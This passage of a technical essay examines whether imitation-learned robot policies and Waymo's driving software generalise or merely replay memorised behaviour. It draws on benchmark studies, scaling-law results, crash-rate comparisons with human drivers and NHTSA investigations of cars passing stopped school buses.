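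Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested the lookup explanation on Tool-Hang, a harder simulated task that requires precise insertion and a lot of contact between objects. A policy that combined the actions from the five most similar recorded situations succeeded in at most 12 per cent of attempts. Flow policies, which remove noise much as diffusion policies do, averaged 78 per cent, and ordinary regression averaged 58 per cent. Pan and colleagues accept that a lookup table may explain success on simpler tasks, such as moving a can.

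This is good evidence that replay can't account for precise work. It doesn't rule out every lookup table, because the policy in this test blended five demonstrations, whereas ALT replays only one and uses a trained network to measure similarity.

Pan and colleagues also question the usual explanation for the success of these policies, that they can choose between different valid movements. Across 28 simulated benchmarks, regression policies did about as well as flow policies on most tasks when both used the same network design. Averaging 64 of a flow policy's proposed movements hardly lowered its success rate, even in situations that seemed to offer a choice, and on Tool-Hang the rate fell from 80 to 76 per cent.

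The advantage on precise tasks came from refining a movement in steps and adding noise during training. A policy that did both, with just two steps, succeeded on Tool-Hang 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for policies that did only one. In slightly unfamiliar situations, the better policies also kept their actions closer to combinations of the expert's actions in similar situations. This behaviour falls between exact replay and free invention, and Pan and colleagues say they don't know why it happens.

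Low error on recorded demonstrations is a poor guide to how well a policy will control a robot arm, as it is for cars. When one flow policy used three steps instead of one, its success rate rose from 6 to 72 per cent, but its error on held-out demonstrations barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.092.

### Reaching for an object that has moved

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as the driving policy SimLingo, are trained on far more varied data than a policy that learns from 30 demonstrations. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where objects start.

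They therefore changed the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings, and ran each task 50 times. They tested OpenVLA and two other VLAs, π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Success rates that were above 90 per cent on the standard test fell to as low as 0.0 per cent.

In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In another scene, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

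New positions and new tasks reduced performance the most, while the models often coped with recoloured objects and reworded instructions. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a model that ignores it.

They attribute the failures to rote memorisation, but a shortcut would produce many of the same results. If the bottle is in nearly the same place in every demonstration, "reach for that place" fits all of them, much as "run to the right" fitted every level of CoinRun. The model would learn the same rule if one demonstration were deleted. Either way, we can't tell from the standard LIBERO score whether a model has one of these faults or finds the bottle by looking for it.

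*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the layout of objects. Modest changes in viewpoint or starting pose lowered the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. Rewording the instructions had little effect, and further tests showed that models tended to ignore them. The two benchmarks use different changes, but both show that models can ignore language and depend heavily on a familiar arrangement.

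### Teaching movement before language

VLAs ignore instructions partly because their training data contain so few of them. A single demonstration may contain hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction. A network can often infer the task from the scene alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, address this by training in two stages. They first train the part of the model that produces movements on images without any instructions, then add the instructions and train the whole model. This is meant to keep the movement network from learning to ignore language while it is still learning to move.

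They tested the method on two of LIBERO-PRO's changes. In one, objects swapped places while the instruction stayed the same. In the other, the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Replaying a demonstration fails in both. The table gives success rates averaged over the four groups of tasks. LangForce, another recent method, trains the model to make its actions depend more on the instruction.

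| Model | Objects swapped | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce was better than π0.5 at following new instructions but worse when objects moved. APT improved on both, though it still failed almost three quarters of the time.

A separate simulated test gives clearer evidence that the first stage helped. When both the objects and the surroundings were new, the full method succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for a version without that stage. Xu and colleagues also report improvements on real robots.

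### Escaping a memorised movement

Real robot arms also reach for an object's old position, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a memory trap. In *Affordance Field Intervention*, they tested π0 on picking up a carrot and putting it in a pot. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with the carrot in a familiar position, but in only 3 with the carrot 10 centimetres away along one axis and 1 at 15 centimetres.

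Their remedy, AFI, does not change the VLA's weights and instead intervenes while the robot is working. A language model identifies the object the robot needs next, and an image-processing model and a depth camera locate it. AFI then maps the space around the robot, giving low scores to positions near the object and high scores to positions near obstacles. If the hand has almost stopped moving but is still far from the object, AFI moves it back to a recent position with a low score. From there it tries several nearby points, uses the VLA to generate possible movements at each, and chooses the movement with the lowest total score.

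The researchers tested this on four real tasks: placing the carrot, removing a lid, putting a pen in a holder and stacking rolls of tape. The table combines the results, with 80 trials per condition for each method.

| Condition | π0 alone | π0 with AFI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89% | 99% |
| Object moved | 43% | 70% |
| Colour or appearance changed | 74% | 90% |
| Different kind of object, or distractors | 60% | 81% |
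| New background | 45% | 79% |

AFI improved performance on all four tasks, but with the carrot 15 centimetres from its familiar position, it succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 20 trials, depending on the direction. It also relies on other models to find the object, so the improvement doesn't mean that the VLA has learned to find it.

In simulation, with objects moved as in LIBERO-PRO, AFI raised π0.5's average success from 54.0 to 75.7 per cent on one group of tasks and from 56.4 to 73.2 per cent on another. Without AFI, π0.5 scored only 20 and 17 per cent on the same two groups in the APT tests, which swapped objects, whereas AFI's tests moved only the target. A model's score on "new positions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what moved and how far.

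### Demonstrations that break the shortcut

Another approach is to change the training data. In *PERTURBOT*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe three shortcuts that a VLA can learn from successful demonstrations. The object nearest the wrist camera is usually the one the robot should pick up, so the VLA may reach for whatever is near the camera. If a bowl appears only in demonstrations of picking up, the robot may grasp the bowl when told to push it. And a demonstrator always lifts after closing the gripper, so the robot may lift even if it has grasped nothing.

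Perturbot makes three changes to the data:

- It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the hand's path, so that the recorded movement is still correct.
- It adds detailed descriptions of the object, its position and the action.
- It adds pieces of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

In the real-robot test, π0.5 had to put a named object in a named container. Each of the 50 test scenes had six objects and three containers, arranged in a way that was not in the training data. The model succeeded in 42 per cent of scenes with ordinary training and 84 per cent with Perturbot. The 95 per cent margins of error were 14 and 10 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

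| Demonstrations | Ordinary training | Perturbot |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 66% |
| 500 | 42% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 96% |

Doubling the ordinary demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 added only 6 points, much less than changing the data did. The comparison slightly favours Perturbot, which also had the random and failed recordings. When Liu and colleagues added only those recordings, success rose from 42 to 56 per cent, whereas adding an equal duration of successful demonstrations raised it only to 46 per cent.

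In separate trials, the robot relied less on the shortcuts. It reached for a distracting object in 20 per cent of trials, down from 68 per cent, and lifted an empty gripper in 24 per cent, down from 82 per cent. It chose the named object, and lifted objects it had grasped, about as often as before.

Those last two checks matter because a policy that ignores its camera can also avoid reaching for distracting objects. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, the robot reached for the distracting object in only 12 per cent of trials, but its success in the 50 scenes fell to 26 per cent.

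They also propose a score that requires no robot trials. It compares a policy's response to two kinds of edit. R measures how much the action changes when it shouldn't, for example because a distracting object has appeared off to the side. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes when it should, for example because the instruction names another object. Both run from 0 to 1, and

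score = 2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. The score is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not replace robot trials.

AFI, Perturbot and APT were all tested on real robots, but on different tasks, so their results don't show which is best. Perturbot's designers also had to know which shortcuts to break, as Pomerleau did when he painted false objects into ALVINN's training images.

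### More rooms and more objects

Varied demonstrations can keep a robot from relying on shortcuts that nobody has identified. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how a robot's performance in new places depends on how varied its training demonstrations are. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They used diffusion policies, the type that replayed cup demonstrations in the study by He and colleagues.

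Lin and colleagues varied the number of environments, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations separately, and tested the policies in environments and on objects that were absent from training. Performance followed an approximate power law:

shortfall from a perfect score ≈ c × (number of training environments or objects)^(−a),

where c and a depend on the task. If a were 0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall. Extra demonstrations in the same environment or with the same object helped up to a point and then made little difference.

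They therefore recommend recording demonstrations in as many places as possible, with a different object in each. About 32 such pairs were generally enough. Four people collected the data for two new tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new environments with new objects.

This is strong evidence that a diffusion policy can work in unfamiliar surroundings. The policy may still have been replaying movements, though. If the demonstrations are varied enough, a replayed movement may suit most new scenes, and Lin and colleagues did not measure similarity as He and colleagues did. The tasks were also short, and a robot that fails one attempt in ten still needs supervision.

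### Cleaning kitchens in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested longer tasks in *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025). Its two-armed, wheeled robots worked in three real homes that were not in the training data. They put dishes in the sink, put items in drawers and tidied bedrooms. Some tasks took 10 to 15 minutes and required many separate actions.

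The model trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes. But 97.6 per cent of the examples in its first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, images with captions, and questions about images. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the model performed considerably worse in new homes. Leaving out the web data mainly made it worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects.

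To measure the effect of variety, the company trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in unfamiliar mock homes. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes.

The homes differed in layout, furniture and objects, so replaying movements from one home would not have been enough in another. But the company tested its own model, and three real homes are too few to estimate how often it would fail in homes generally.

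π0.5's poor scores on LIBERO-PRO don't necessarily contradict these results, because they came from a different version of the model, which engineers had trained further on a narrow set of simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained π0.5 further on one kind of task, and it reached only 42 per cent until they changed the data. A likely explanation is that narrow final training teaches the model new shortcuts that its earlier, more varied training doesn't prevent. This remains a hypothesis, because neither test compared the model before and after its final training.

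### One small policy for many quadrotors

π0.5 combines varied data with billions of weights, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters more. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) shows that a tiny network can transfer to new machines if its training is varied enough. Its policy has 2,084 weights, fewer than half as many as ALVINN, and controls quadrotors, which are small aircraft with four propellers.

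A controller trained for one quadrotor may crash another, because the same motor command produces a different acceleration. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different physical properties. They trained a separate controller for each by reinforcement learning, then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers. Varying the simulator in this way is called domain randomisation.

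The small network's input doesn't identify the quadrotor it is flying. Its recurrent layer carries information from one moment to the next, so its commands can depend on how the aircraft reacted to earlier ones. If a command produces twice the expected acceleration, the aircraft must be light or its motors strong, and the next command should be weaker. The network adjusts within milliseconds, without changing its weights. It has only about two weights per simulated quadrotor, too few to store 1,000 separate controllers.

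The researchers flew ten real quadrotors with this network, without further training. The aircraft weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms and differed in their motors, frames, propellers and control electronics. The policy also handled wind, poking and a change of propellers.

Ghosh and colleagues' theory helps explain why this works. Training on 1,000 quadrotors encourages a network to learn from the results of its actions, whereas training on only one would not.

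RAPTOR shows that a network with only 2,084 weights can work on machines it never trained on. Its input is much simpler than that of a robot tidying a kitchen, because the network receives a few numbers describing the aircraft's position and motion instead of camera images. A simulator can also vary a quadrotor's physics more easily than it can generate realistic homes. The result therefore doesn't show that a network this small could help a robot find a cup.

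## Evidence from cars on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles on public roads. The crash records from those miles come from real traffic instead of a simulator, but they reflect the performance of the whole system, not just the learned policy within it.

### What is on the road

In September 2026 Waymo ran more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. These cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision. Driver-assistance systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Crash records for Level 2 systems are weak evidence about the software alone, because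 the driver may have corrected its mistakes.

Driverless companies such as Waymo and Zoox must report their crashes to the US government but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

The cars rely on more than the learned part of the system. The planner in Waymo's published research receives the positions of road users, a map of the road and the state of the traffic lights from other software. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that are already mapped. A car can also send a request for help to a remote worker. Waymo has told regulators that it designed features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. These features could be either hand-written rules or behaviour learned in training.

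### Half a million hours of recordings

In 2018, Waymo's ChauffeurNet had trouble with parked cars when trained by plain imitation on about 30 million examples. Waymo's newer research uses far more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. They used recordings of Waymo's human safety drivers covering 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, which they cut into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, the network received 5 seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users.

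They measured how the error on separate validation recordings changed with C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With the best network size for each value of C, the error followed

error = a × C⁻ᵇ + E,

where a, b and E are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain however much computing they used. The best number of weights grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44. Ten times as much computing therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many weights and 2.8 times as many examples.

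For the same amount of computing, the best networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs more data because most recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight. They don't know whether E reflects real unpredictability in traffic or comes from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples or the simplified inputs.

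These networks had much less room to memorise than the diffusion policies that replayed a few dozen robot demonstrations. If Waymo's largest network trained on the whole dataset, it had one weight for every 4.6 examples. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 7 bits per example, far too few to store the paths of eight road users. The network could still have stored some rare examples. Baniodeh and colleagues mention a study by Yao and colleagues in which the largest driving models overfit.

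### Did closed-loop driving improve?

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether lower error led to better driving. They briefly trained each network to plan for the Waymo car alone, given a route, and then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the network proposed 128 paths, and the car followed the start of the one that was closest on average to the rest, with an adjustment for progress along the route.

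Waymo's models failed less often as training used more computing, roughly in line with their open-loop error. In the comparison of seven CARLA models, however, path error was a poor guide to closed-loop driving. The CARLA models differed in design and training, while Waymo's differed mainly in size and amount of training, so open-loop error may rank versions of one design well but different designs badly.

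A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so fewer failures does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. The researchers acknowledge that their range of computing budgets was too small to establish a firm law for closed-loop driving. All the tests took place in simulation. Unlike Fail2Drive, they did not change individual cues, so they could not reveal shortcuts.

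In another experiment, relevant to how a planner might prepare for a new city, the researchers trained networks only on the movements of other road users, not on the Waymo car's own. The networks still predicted the Waymo car's movements reasonably well, and 10 miles of observed driving were as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of demonstrated driving. However, Waymo's own cars collected all the observations, so the result may not hold for video from other sources.

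### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

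Waymo's own figures cover more miles and are limited here to crashes with injuries. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes worth reporting | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −76% to −60% |
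| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes. That count excludes crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report in time.

The intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the comparison itself. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, many of them by its own researchers.

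These choices matter most in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35 per cent fewer crashes there than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting for busy streets may explain some of the difference. Both find a large advantage overall, but its size depends heavily on the human baseline.

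Waymo's cars would not have driven 271 million miles with so few injuries if their system could only repeat what it had stored, because traffic is never the same twice. But this is the mildest test of generalisation, since only the traffic is new and the cars drive the same mapped streets every day. Waymo also notes that the cities in its comparison get no significant snow, so the figures provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

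### Moving to a new city

Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five cities in Waymo's data. The table shows crashes with any injury, up to June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
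| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, and it is no higher in the two newer cities than in Los Angeles. The rates imply about 11 injury crashes in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. Because these counts are so small, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 0.26 to 0.93 per million miles in Austin and from 0.33 to 1.67 in Atlanta. Both intervals are well below the human rates, but Atlanta's true rate could still be twice that of the older cities.

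Performance just after launch is harder to judge. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin up to the end of 2024 was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small because Waymo had begun limited service there only that year. Its injury rate in the city fell from 0.70 per million miles in the March 2026 data to 0.52 in the June data. The fall could reflect better software, more local data or chance.

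Waymo also chooses which cities to enter, maps them beforehand and starts small. The crash data don't show how much local driving the software had trained on before launch. Success in Atlanta is therefore evidence that the company can extend its service to new places, but not of how well an unchanged policy would drive in a city absent from its training data. The test of PlanT 2.0 without Town13 did measure how a policy drives in a town it hadn't trained on.

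### How many miles would prove that fatal crashes are rarer?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, putting the driverless rate below that with 95 per cent confidence takes

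3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo's total is just short of this, but its record isn't free of deaths. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Another person died in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an unoccupied Waymo car. Waymo may not have been at fault in either crash, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault.

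After two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.30, because when the expected number of deaths is 6.30, the chance of two or fewer is 5 per cent. The distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in March 2026, the fleet would cover the remaining 306 million in about 77 weeks, if these were the only deaths so far and nobody else died.

A small improvement takes far longer to prove. If the true driverless rate is 20 per cent below the human one, or 0.872, then the distance needed, in units of 100 million miles, is about

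1.645² × 0.872 / (1.09 − 0.872)² ≈ 50.

That is 5 billion miles, which would take 24 years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo can already report a clear difference in serious injuries because they are more common than deaths.

The national death rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo updates its software several times a year. One version with a known fault was in use for about 11 weeks in 2025. Even at 4 million miles a week, it would have driven only 44 million miles in that time, so no single version is likely to drive far enough to be proven safe on its own record.

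### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. A Waymo car stopped beside one such bus, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. After media reports of the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, opened an investigation in October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

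Two months later Waymo gave regulators a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the rest of the explanation, that the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way. The fault affected software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November.

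*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the update. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

A remote worker's answer contributed to one of the later cases. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

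In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

None of these incidents caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash rates. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If so, the recorded violations are a small share of those encounters.

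### Dark traffic lights, roadworks and a child in the road

In December 2025 a major power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) attributes this to confusion over the missing lights, but that is the reporters' explanation, not an investigator's finding. A planner trained on few examples of junctions with failed traffic lights might behave this way, but so might a system designed to stop whenever its confidence was low.

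In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars drove around construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star reported that federal data for Phoenix contained no incidents connected with motorway roadworks. It is not known whether Waymo's cars relied on particular signs or cones, as some policies in Fail2Drive did. The recordings in Baniodeh and colleagues' study included both motorways and construction zones, so if Waymo's cars were trained on similar data, a complete lack of examples is unlikely to explain the problem.

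On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. This case had the most serious outcome, but the software may not have failed. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been driving differently so close to a school at drop-off time.

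### Why these cases don't prove memorisation

The same visible mistake can have several causes. The table lists possible causes of passing a stopped school bus, with a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test on the software version involved |
|---|---|
| The car did not detect the signals | Compare what the software detected with the camera images |
| The feature for priority vehicles made it move | Switch the feature off and replay the scene |
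| A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Replay the scene with the right answer |
| The planner relied on a shortcut | Change the suspected cue but leave the signals on |
| The planner memorised a training example | Retrain without that example and replay the scene |

Waymo's explanations and the NTSB's preliminary findings point to the first three causes, each in a different incident or group of incidents, but they don't rule out a shortcut. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo met Austin's school district in December 2025 to review the collection of data on different light patterns. The company may therefore have suspected that its software did not recognise some buses' signals, which would be a failure to generalise in perception rather than in planning.

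Outsiders can't run these tests, because neither the software nor its training data is public. Waymo could run them only if it kept the software version that was driving at the time. The last test would be the hardest, because Waymo would also have to find and remove every similar recording.
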